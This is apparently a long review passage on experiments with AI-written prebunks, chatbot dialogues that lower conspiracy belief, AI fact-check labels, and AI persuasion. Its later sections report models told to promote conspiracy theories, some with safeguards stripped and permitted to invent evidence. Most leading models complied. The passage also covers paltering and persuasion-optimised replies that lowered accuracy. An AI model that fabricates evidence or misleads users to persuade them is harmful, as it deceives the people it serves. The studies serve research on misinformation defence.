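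The prebunk lowered belief in the rumour by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the difference came from stopping the rumour from persuading people. Average belief rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read the unrelated article, and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read the prebunk. A smaller effect remained a week later. Confidence in true facts about elections also rose, which is some evidence that the prebunk didn't make people more doubtful in general.

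Articles that people had reviewed worked no better than articles by the model alone. That is encouraging for automation, although the researchers had refined the model's instructions over many drafts and given it answers to common questions, taken from CISA, the US agency that helps protect elections from interference.

The second experiment was larger and added a chatbot. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, surveyed 5,432 registered voters through the polling company YouGov between 24 October and 4 November 2024. They randomly assigned each person a topic, either fraud by non-citizens or errors in the voter rolls. Some received a prebunk of two rumours on that topic, and the others received a placebo about making a voting plan and laws that stop people with criminal convictions from voting. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced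 all the material, as articles or in conversation.

Everyone then read two real articles containing the rumours, such as the claim that thousands of dead people were still on New Mexico's voter rolls, and rated how much they agreed. The researchers questioned 4,385 of them again between 11 and 15 November, after Donald Trump won. The table shows the difference between the prebunk and placebo groups on scales from 0 to 10.

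| Outcome | Straight afterwards | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours on the assigned topic | -0.32 | -0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | -0.48 | -0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The immediate effect on belief in the assigned rumours was almost the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans. Democrats started at about 2.5 and Republicans at about 7, so the effect was small compared with the gap between them. Most people who believed the rumours would still believe them after a prebunk of this strength.

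The election result probably masked the prebunk's effect on election confidence. People trust an election more when their side wins, and the Republicans' confidence rose by much more than any prebunk could have added. Beliefs about specific rumours changed less, so the prebunk's smaller effect on them was still detectable.

Linegar and colleagues interpret the drop in belief in rumours about the other topic as a sign of broader resistance. It may be, but the two topics overlap because both concern ineligible people on the voter rolls, and the chatbot could also draw on general facts about election security. More importantly, participants rated only false rumours, so the study can't show whether they became better at judging election stories or more ready to dismiss any report of a problem. Their increased confidence in elections suggests that they hadn't become cynical about everything, but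 a voter who had learned to trust the system might also dismiss a true report of a fault in it. Testing this would require participants to rate true stories about election errors alongside the rumours.

### Why the chatbot's result is hard to compare

The chatbot and the articles had about the same effect on belief in the rumours, although the researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better because people could question it and object. The chatbot followed a script. One part of the program classified each user message, another decided whether to move on to the next question, and a third wrote the reply.

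That comparison is much weaker than the overall result. The researchers assigned about 90% of participants to the chatbot and 10% to the articles, which gave a precise estimate for the chatbot but left only 624 people in the article group, including those who read the placebo. A rough calculation from the study's margins of error suggests that it could reliably detect a difference between the two formats only if it were about a third of a point, which is as large as the whole effect of the prebunk. The data rule out a very large advantage for the chatbot, but it could still be usefully better than the articles.

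Many participants also barely used the chatbot; 31% of the 4,808 people assigned to it sent fewer than three messages. Excluding them and those who had only glanced at the articles increased the immediate effect on rumour belief from 0.32 to 0.46 points. But people who keep talking to a chatbot may differ from those who leave, and somewhat more people stayed with the placebo conversation than with the prebunk. The 0.32-point effect is the better guide to what a campaign could expect.

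Open-ended AI conversations about conspiracy theories have produced larger effects, so this chatbot's script may have limited its effect. Either way, an article costs less than a chatbot, and the developer can check the text before anyone reads it.

### A playbook of persuasion

All these election prebunks required somebody to know the rumour beforehand. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that requirement by teaching the techniques that recur across false claims. Earlier researchers had chosen a few techniques by hand. Guo's team used GPT-4o to label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, in 51 languages, and sorted the labels into 48 strategies in 13 groups.

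Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fabricated information and appeals to fear, and this pattern held in all 15 languages with enough claims to check. But more than three quarters of the claims were false or misleading, so these figures don't show whether the same strategies are less common in true news. The full briefing therefore included a reminder that the use of a persuasive technique does not prove a claim false.

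In a preregistered experiment, 749 American adults received the full briefing, part of it, a simple prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Each then rated 20 claims, 13 of them false, on a seven-point scale. The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on unfamiliar topics and close to zero for claims on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was practically the same in every group.

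The gain on unfamiliar claims matters because influence operations often spread stories that nobody has checked yet. But each group had only about 150 people, participants reported their familiarity with the claims after the briefing, and more of them dropped out of the groups that had to learn the strategies. GPT-4o also wrote all the false claims. The result for true claims is more solid and bears most directly on the dispute about doubt.

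Guo and colleagues also gave the briefing to language models that rated claims as simulated survey respondents. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the gap between ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points, a far larger increase than among people. The reminder was necessary because, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the strategies without it, the model's ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims did not fall. Both models are old, but a developer that gives its own model a list of warning signs should check for the same problem.

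The playbook can also help attackers. Simulated readers rated false claims written with its guidance as more believable, with the average rating rising from 2.68 to 2.94. Briefing those readers more than cancelled the increase, but most people in a real audience would not have been briefed.

### What a developer would need to know in advance

Election rumours suit prebunking because they return every few years in similar forms. A developer could use existing official information to prepare articles about voting machines or dead voters months ahead. However, nobody outside the operation could have warned about the specific false accusation against James Talarico before the video appeared. A warning about Storm-1516's habit of staging videos was possible, but that would have been a technique prebunk, whose benefits are less certain.

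A developer that catches a campaign at the planning stage, as OpenAI did with one against Japan's prime minister, might have time to warn people about the specific claim. But many operations never find an audience, and a public warning might give a smear more attention than the operation could. Even if readers believed the warning, the target might prefer that they had never heard the accusation.

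The developer would also have to decide whom to warn. Furutani and colleagues treat this as a mathematical problem of choosing k people in a social network to warn so that as few users as possible end up sharing a false claim. In their model, each user has a susceptibility q between 0 and 1, which is the chance that they believe the claim and pass it on when it reaches them from a believer. A prebunk lowers this to (1 − ε)q, where ε is the strength of the prebunk for that person.

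Finding the best set of people to warn is impractical in a large network because no fast exact method is known for this class of problem. But each additional warning adds less than the one before, so repeatedly picking the next most useful person comes provably close to the best result. Furutani's team developed a faster approximation and tested it in simulations on real network data. The model optimistically assumes that anyone who receives a correction first will believe it, whatever their politics.

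It also assumes that somebody knows who is connected to whom and can estimate how gullible each person is. A platform might be able to do that, but a developer without a platform generally could not, and many users would object to either one trying. Showing everyone the same warning avoids the profiling, and the election experiments found no sign that it would work on only one party's supporters. Warning only the most susceptible people would take fewer messages, but in late October 2024 it would have meant an AI company sending election messages mainly to Republicans.

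## Experiments on AI conversations and replies that correct false beliefs

In a conversation, a language model can respond to the reasons a particular person gives for a belief, which a fixed fact-check cannot do. In experiments, such conversations have lowered belief in conspiracy theories far more than short user comments lower belief in ordinary misinformation. Short AI replies in a thread have a much smaller effect, and neither the conversations nor the replies seem to make people better at judging new claims on their own.

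### The original conspiracy experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) began this research with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They suspected that people who believe conspiracy theories had simply never seen evidence that addressed their own reasons for believing. Many psychologists thought instead that people hold on to these theories despite evidence because the theories meet emotional needs.

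They recruited Americans online and asked each one to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, summarized each answer in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They excluded from the analysis anyone who gave a rating below 50 or had not described a conspiracy theory, which left 2,190 believers across two experiments.

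The study then randomly assigned each believer to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's explanation and rating, and instructions to talk them out of the belief. It opened with a rebuttal, and the conversation ran for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards they rated the same statement again, and participants in the first experiment rated it twice more, after ten days and after two months.

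Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In both, treated participants lost about 20% of their initial confidence. The effect had not noticeably faded after two months. About 14% of participants skipped the follow-up, but if all of them had returned to their old beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

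Most believers still believed the theory afterward, but less firmly. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended with a belief rating below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points with a wide margin of error, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

These figures are much larger than the effects of short user comments, which often moved belief by only a few percent of the scale. Part of the gap arises because Costello and colleagues studied only believers, while comment experiments include many people who never believed the claim and so have little room to change.

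A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims, taken from sample conversations on 11 kinds of conspiracy theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. But the model could not search the web, and people have written about most of these theories for decades. A story that an influence operation had just invented would be a much harder test. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and their belief did not fall significantly, but there were too few of them to show how reliably the model recognises a real conspiracy.

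### What does the persuading

A conversation with an AI might change a person's mind through its evidence, politeness, length, the apparent neutrality of a machine, or just the attention. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these one at a time in *Just the Facts*. In their first experiment, 1,290 believers each had one of eight versions of the GPT-4 conversation.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
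|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | They told the model to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | They asked for the shortest persuasive replies, which halved the length | 13.8 |
| Overt | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Abstracted summary | The statement people rated left out the evidence they had cited | 13.3 |
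| Belief first | People rated their belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | They told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts clearly did worse than the baseline. The model in that version still said that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking participants to think of the victims of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

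The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so politeness or neutrality might still have a smaller effect. Instructing a model to avoid facts also removes several things at once, including sources, precision and alternative explanations. Even so, specific evidence appears to account for most of the effect. That fits the older finding that a correction works better when it explains what did happen.

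The second experiment in *Just the Facts* used GPT-5.2 and 903 believers. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and an unrelated one by 1.4. In a third group, who read a single message from the model and could not reply, belief fell by 11.8 points. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

This matters for automated counterspeech because most replies on a social platform are single messages. But the message in the experiment responded to two written answers in which the participant had described the theory and the evidence for it. A program replying to a post has only the post to work from, which may be one angry sentence or a shared video.

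Knowing a person's own reasons for a belief is probably valuable because those reasons vary so much. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues examined the arguments 112 people gave for the "Great Replacement", a theory that a hidden group is deliberately replacing white populations. About 60% of the distinct arguments came from only one person each, so a standard fact-check would miss most of them.

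Conversations with a model seem to reduce false beliefs even when participants think they are talking to a human. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk to a model about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief. They told some participants it was an AI and others that it was a human expert, and the reduction in belief did not differ significantly between the two groups. This gives developers a reason to label their bots honestly, since disguising them as human appears to gain nothing.

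Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. People with fairly low trust still changed their beliefs by more than 10 points.

*Just the Facts* concludes that if evidence is what persuades people, a well-informed human could do as well as a model. But a model can draw on information about nearly every theory and answer thousands of people at once. Evidence can also be used to persuade people of falsehoods. Gleave, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that a model told to argue for a conspiracy theory can win people over too.

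### Prejudice and breaking news

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder case than theories about the moon landing because they are centuries old and tied to prejudice. In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six such theories. One comparison group had the usual conversation on an unrelated topic, and another read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

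The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated one and by 9.3 points more than the bare statement that the belief was dangerous. Some participants might lower their ratings just to please the researchers, but those who read the statement had the same reason to do so, and their ratings fell much less. The result also suggests that a system that labels a claim "false" without an explanation may do less to change beliefs.

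Attitudes toward Jews did not improve overall, but they improved by about 7 points out of 100 among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view. The conversation was somewhat less effective for the most antisemitic participants.

The effect also faded more than in the original experiments. Rabb and colleagues questioned 896 of the participants again after about five weeks and estimated that 49% of the initial effect on belief remained. The treatment group kept most of its change. Its average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 after treatment and had risen only to 70.3 by the follow-up. The gap between the groups shrank largely because belief in the control group had fallen too.

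*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test under conditions closer to those of an influence operation. It took place in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when some Democrats thought the attack was staged and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. The 789 participants had a five-turn conversation with a model about their theory, talked to a model about something else, or read a fact sheet about the attack.

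People who had the debunking conversation ended with conspiracy belief 0.38 standard deviations lower than the comparison groups. Two months later, after another attempt to kill Trump, those who had had the conversation were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about it.

The model had fewer facts to offer than it would have had about the Kennedy assassination. Analysis of the conversations suggests that it succeeded partly by encouraging critical thinking and caution about what anyone could yet know. This complicates the conclusion that evidence is the main reason these conversations change beliefs. In a data void like the one around the Talarico video, "nobody knows yet" may be the only accurate reply, and this experiment gives some reason to think it can help. The experiment didn't test whether people also became slower to accept true reports about the attack.

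One team designed nearly all of this research. Rand, Pennycook and Costello's list, *Human-AI dialogue research*, also includes studies of climate scepticism, vaccination against HPV (a virus that can cause cancer) and attitudes toward Muslims. The range of topics and the use of models from two companies are reassuring, but most of the studies share a procedure, so a flaw in it could affect them all. *Just the Facts* addresses two possible flaws by showing that neither the wording of the rated statement nor the timing of the first rating accounted for the result.

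### A changed belief without a new skill

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a different test, which used real photographs with false captions in the United States, India and Singapore. One photograph, a news picture of trains in Singapore, had circulated with a caption about the metro in Indian cities.

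Participants received links to sources, a written explanation, a conversation with a chatbot, or no correction. The chatbot, which ran on Meta's Llama 3.1, followed a five-step script with questions about the picture, the caption, the source and the surrounding evidence, and gave its verdict only at the end. The researchers measured discernment from ratings of both true and false items.

In the main analysis of about 2,200 people, the chatbot improved discernment by 0.097 standard deviations, or roughly 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The links and the written explanation had no significant effect on discernment. Each of the three corrections lowered people's stated willingness to share false items by about 0.12 standard deviations. That measure covered only false items, and people might have become less willing to share true ones too.

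A week later, no group had an advantage over people who had received no correction. The chatbot group had fallen by 0.10 points relative to them, roughly cancelling its initial gain. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that the chatbot did some harm, chiefly because participants in India also got worse at judging claims it had never discussed. The evidence for harm is thin, since the combined decline was not quite statistically significant and the American results in one of the tests went in the opposite direction.

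These findings are consistent with the lasting effects on conspiracy beliefs because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Someone who thinks the moon landing was fake may cite the flag, which seems to wave where there is no wind. The model explains that a rod along the top edge held it out. Two months later the person may still remember the rod and still rate the theory lower than before. But knowing about the rod doesn't help them decide whether a photograph shows a train in Mumbai or Singapore. They need a habit for that, such as searching for the original picture, which a single conversation rarely creates.

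*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items without the AI. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while the AI was helping. On the new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because participants missed more of the fakes.

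The researchers interpret this as growing dependence on the AI. However, the study had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without an AI, so boredom could also explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the AI, did not fall significantly. The study does show fairly well that people who were right with the AI's help did not become better at judging news without it.

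The distinction between beliefs and skills does not explain everything. In Singapore, the chatbot group's decline was concentrated in items that participants had already seen the week before, where a lasting correction should have helped most. This result comes from a small subgroup, but it gives some reason to doubt that every corrected belief stays corrected. The chatbots were also very different. Costello and colleagues' chatbot argued at length against a belief the person already held, while the one Jaidka's team used asked scripted questions about pictures most participants had no stake in. Some participants complained that this second chatbot was slow and repeated itself.

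There is also some evidence that the effect can spread to new claims. In the first of the 2024 experiments, belief in 15 other well-known conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points after a conversation about just one. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with an AI were also less likely to believe conspiracy theories about the second. But these measures mostly involve false theories, so greater suspicion of conspiracy theories in general would produce the same results as better judgement. Prebunking studies have often had the same ambiguity.

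For a developer, answering a claim differs in practice from educating an audience, because a model that corrects one rumour will probably have to correct the next one as well.

### Short replies in threads and feeds

Most people who see a correction on a platform are bystanders. Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, showed American parents a simulated Reddit thread. In it, a user claimed that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases, and either an account called "AI_checker" or an ordinary user replied with the same correction. The analysis covered 1,576 parents, including a control group that saw no thread.

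Parents who saw the bot's correction scored 3.53 out of 5 for accuracy about the claim, compared with 3.26 in the control group. Those who saw the ordinary user's correction scored 3.34, which was not significantly different from either of the other scores. Attitudes toward the vaccine stayed the same.

In other versions, a second user replied that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. Correcting this claim made no measurable difference, whether the bot repeated its first message or answered the new point. No group that saw a second correction was significantly more accurate about either claim than parents who had seen nothing.

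This looks like a serious problem for bots in real threads, where someone usually answers back, although the new argument may not have undone the first correction. Accuracy about the original claim was still between 3.42 and 3.50 in these groups, and with about 220 people in each, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The failure is clearer for the second claim, which is harder to correct with facts because it is partly a value judgement about when a child needs protection.

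The experiment is also better evidence about the label "AI" than about what a model can write, since the bot's messages were fixed texts. But many parents did not notice the label. Depending on the version, only 46% to 60% could say whether a bot or a person had posted the first correction.

The label may matter more to some audiences than to others. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) analysed how 1,209 Republicans, of 1,450 recruited, behaved in a simulated social media feed. Fictional users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and some posts carried a fact-checking label from an AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes.

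Without a label, participants reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5% of misleading posts. Across all types, labels lowered this share by 1.8 percentage points. AI labels worked best, while those from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. If so, AI could quickly lose that reputation, and its advantage, once a company's bot began to contradict Republican politicians in public. The experiment also used labels, which don't draw the poster into an argument as a reply does.

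A model can also join a discussion as one of several participants. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) put 1,265 people into live groups around the time of the 2024 US election. Participants rated a political statement on a five-point scale, read three responses and could then change their rating. In some groups, all three responses came from other participants, while in the others, one came from a bot that adapted its argument to the reader's likely news sources and preferred style.

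Ratings moved toward the truth by 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it. That is a respectable effect for one short message among competing opinions, with no conversation. However, the researchers had told the bot whether each statement was true. A deployed model would have to work that out itself, so the result shows what a bot could achieve if it were always right.

Participants then chose three of six accounts to follow. About 38% followed the bot in all three rounds, when one in eight would have done so by chance, which suggests that it had some appeal. About 70% followed it at least once, but this is weaker evidence, because random choices would have produced an even higher share. People in the groups with bots also followed humans with more accurate views. This may be partly because those groups had more such people to follow, since everyone in them had a bot of their own.

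### From a willing participant to an audience

All these effects apply to people who received the correction. The average effect on an audience is the share of people who take part multiplied by the effect on those who do. If a platform offers a debunking bot to everyone who believes a rumour, 5% of them use it, and the conversation lowers their belief by 12 points, the average fall among believers is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 points. If one in five of the platform's users believed the rumour to begin with, the average fall across all its users is 0.12 points.

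A much weaker message can reduce average belief as much as a conversation does if more people see it. If half of the believers read a note that lowers each reader's belief by 1.2 points, the average fall across all believers is also 0.6 points. This is the main argument for putting short corrections where people already are, even though conversations have a much larger effect on each participant in experiments.

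The calculation assumes that the 5% who accept would respond like the people in the experiments, which is doubtful. The best evidence on who takes part without being paid is from DebunkBot, a public website that the conspiracy researchers set up when their 2024 paper appeared. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined the site's records from the first few months. More than 30,000 people had visited, and most never finished a conversation. Among those who gave their politics, 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% Republican, and more had a doctorate than had only finished high school.

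About 61% of the users in Dollman's analysis were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change the bot caused, and some visitors were clearly joking. Most visitors came because of news coverage of the study, so they may not resemble the people who would accept an offer to talk to a bot on a platform. Still, they don't seem to include the audience that a campaign against election rumours would most want to reach.

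Paid participants are much more patient. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, only 5% of the people who began the full debunking conversation left before the final rating. The researchers also excluded 483 of the 2,082 people who started the survey because they were using mobile devices, where many people see rumours. Dropping inattentive participants makes an experiment more precise, but it leaves out people who would half-read a real reply or scroll past it.

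The measured effect can be real even though participants were paid. When the 2024 team repeated its experiment with a pool of notoriously inattentive survey takers, belief still fell by 11 points. But recruited samples cannot show whether a person would start the conversation, stay in it when it became uncomfortable, or hold to the new belief after friends had argued back. They also cannot show how the most committed believers, such as people who organise around a theory, would respond. Costello and colleagues thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

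They suggested bringing the correction to people instead, through answers to web searches or AI accounts that reply to misleading posts. That would reach a larger share of people, but they would not have consented, as every participant in these experiments had. A believer who agreed to discuss a theory with a machine may react quite differently to one that replies to a post uninvited. Rabb and colleagues also suggest that people might see the bot as part of the plot and believe the theory more strongly. They recommend being open about the bot's purpose and instructions, but nobody has yet tested whether that would reassure someone who already distrusts the company behind it.

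## Experiments on AI that is wrong, slanted or told to mislead

AI conversations seem to lower belief in conspiracy theories mainly because they supply specific evidence, but that evidence may not have to be true to persuade people. In several large experiments, models told to mislead changed people's minds about as much as models told to inform. Mistaken AI fact-checks also made people trust true news less. Some safeguards favour the truth, but not every developer has built them in.

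### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in too many other ways. They then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, they allowed the model to invent evidence whichever side it argued.

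The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost almost all its safeguards through further training. Average belief started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it. The difference between the sizes of these changes could easily be due to chance. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. That model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, so OpenAI's safeguards at the time made practically no difference.

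In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. Promotion persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

People did not seem to rate the model lower for deceiving them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they learned more from them. They also found the misleading model more collaborative than the debunking model and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be partly because the misleading model agreed with something they already found plausible. But in the paper's pooled analysis of conversations in which the model had followed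 its instructions, the debunking model was rated slightly higher.

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false claims before misled participants left, so nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

### What limited the harm

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues tested a truth constraint by withdrawing permission to invent evidence and telling the ordinary GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the results with those of five other versions that mostly followed their instructions. The last column gives the share of pro-conspiracy claims that another model scored as false.

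| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The constraint removed most of the misleading effect and did not significantly weaken debunking. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of promotional conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In those conversations, it often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. But even when the model followed its instructions, promotion had only 64% of the effect it had with the ordinary GPT-4o.

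The remaining effect shows that a model can mislead people with true statements, which is known as paltering. For example, it could describe the CIA's real MK Ultra programme at length to someone who suspects that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals. The person could end up more convinced of something false even if every sentence were accurate.

The fourth experiment compared models from four developers with their normal safeguards in place. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 21%. In most of its other conversations it argued against the theory, and sometimes it declined. Among people who were supposed to hear GPT-5.2 argue for their theory, belief fell by 14 points. All four models are now out of date, so the ranking may have changed. The result shows that a capable model can resist instructions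 to mislead, and that three leading developers had released models that mostly followed them.

Corrections also worked. After the misleading conversation in the first experiment, participants learned that the AI might have used false information, and a second model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the second model had the full transcript and spoke to people minutes after they had been misled. Someone misled by an influence operation's chatbot is unlikely to get a correction that quick and complete.

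The most encouraging result for counterspeech comes from the fourth experiment, in which participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion raised the share of supportive posts by less than 9 points with any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Influence operations get most of their reach through other people's accounts, so making people less willing to post in support of a theory could matter more than changing their private beliefs. But nobody published anything, and people may be less careful on a real platform.

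### A model as the judge of accuracy

The researchers used AI models to check 95,707 claims from the first three experiments because there were too many to check by hand. One model split the replies into separate claims, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false. The conclusion that the truth constraint made the model more truthful depends on these scores, but the changes in belief don't.

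The scores are more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring how often a model is wrong. Earlier work found close agreement between the scoring model and professional fact-checkers, but the two could still disagree about unusual claims. A scoring model that searches the web may find the same mistaken article that misled the model it is judging, or find nothing if the event is recent.

Scoring claims separately also misses paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and by 5.1 points under the truth constraint. A developer that checked its system's output sentence by sentence could therefore overlook a misleading argument.

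A truth constraint shares some of these weaknesses because it relies on the model's information about what is true. The scoring model rated 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories as false and 2% as true. The experiment therefore shows that the constraint helps when the conspiracy theory is wrong, but it provides almost no evidence about cases in which the official account is wrong.

### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

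*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is risky for a developer to make its counterspeech as persuasive as possible. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults who had talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. The models were told to persuade people of a position using one of eight strategies. They were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, moving opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given no particular strategy.

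Telling the models to rely on facts made them less accurate. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

Training had a similar effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models from Meta, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy differed much more between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

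Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. Multiplying these figures gives about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

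The false claims do not seem to make the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all the settings, the number of claims predicted persuasion, and inaccuracy added nothing further. An expert responding for Science Media Centre Spain makes the same distinction. The false claims likely appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones and makes up the rest.

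This seems to conflict with the truth constraint experiment, in which requiring accuracy made promotion much less persuasive. The subject matter probably explains the difference. A model can find plenty of accurate evidence for either side of a debate about taxes or transport, but very little for the claim that the moon landing was faked. If so, a truth constraint barely weakens honest counterspeech, but it also does little to stop a model from taking one side of an ordinary political dispute.

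The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is also avoidable. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the open models on examples of successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion did not change significantly. The danger comes from selecting replies for their effect on opinion without also checking whether they are true. A developer would be doing much the same thing if it judged its counterspeech only by how many people it persuaded.

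Models told to stick to facts can also be more accurate when arguing for one side than the other. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Models instructed to be respectful and fact-based argued for a candidate, and they had the most influence on people who had initially opposed that candidate. In all three countries, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents.

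Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that imbalances in the models' knowledge are responsible for the gap. A bias in the automated fact-checking could also have widened it. Whatever the cause, a company that gave its model the same instructions for every party could still end up misleading one party's voters more often.

### When an AI fact-check is wrong

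A system can also mislead people when everyone involved wants it to be accurate. An early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or by people. Part of the sample said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

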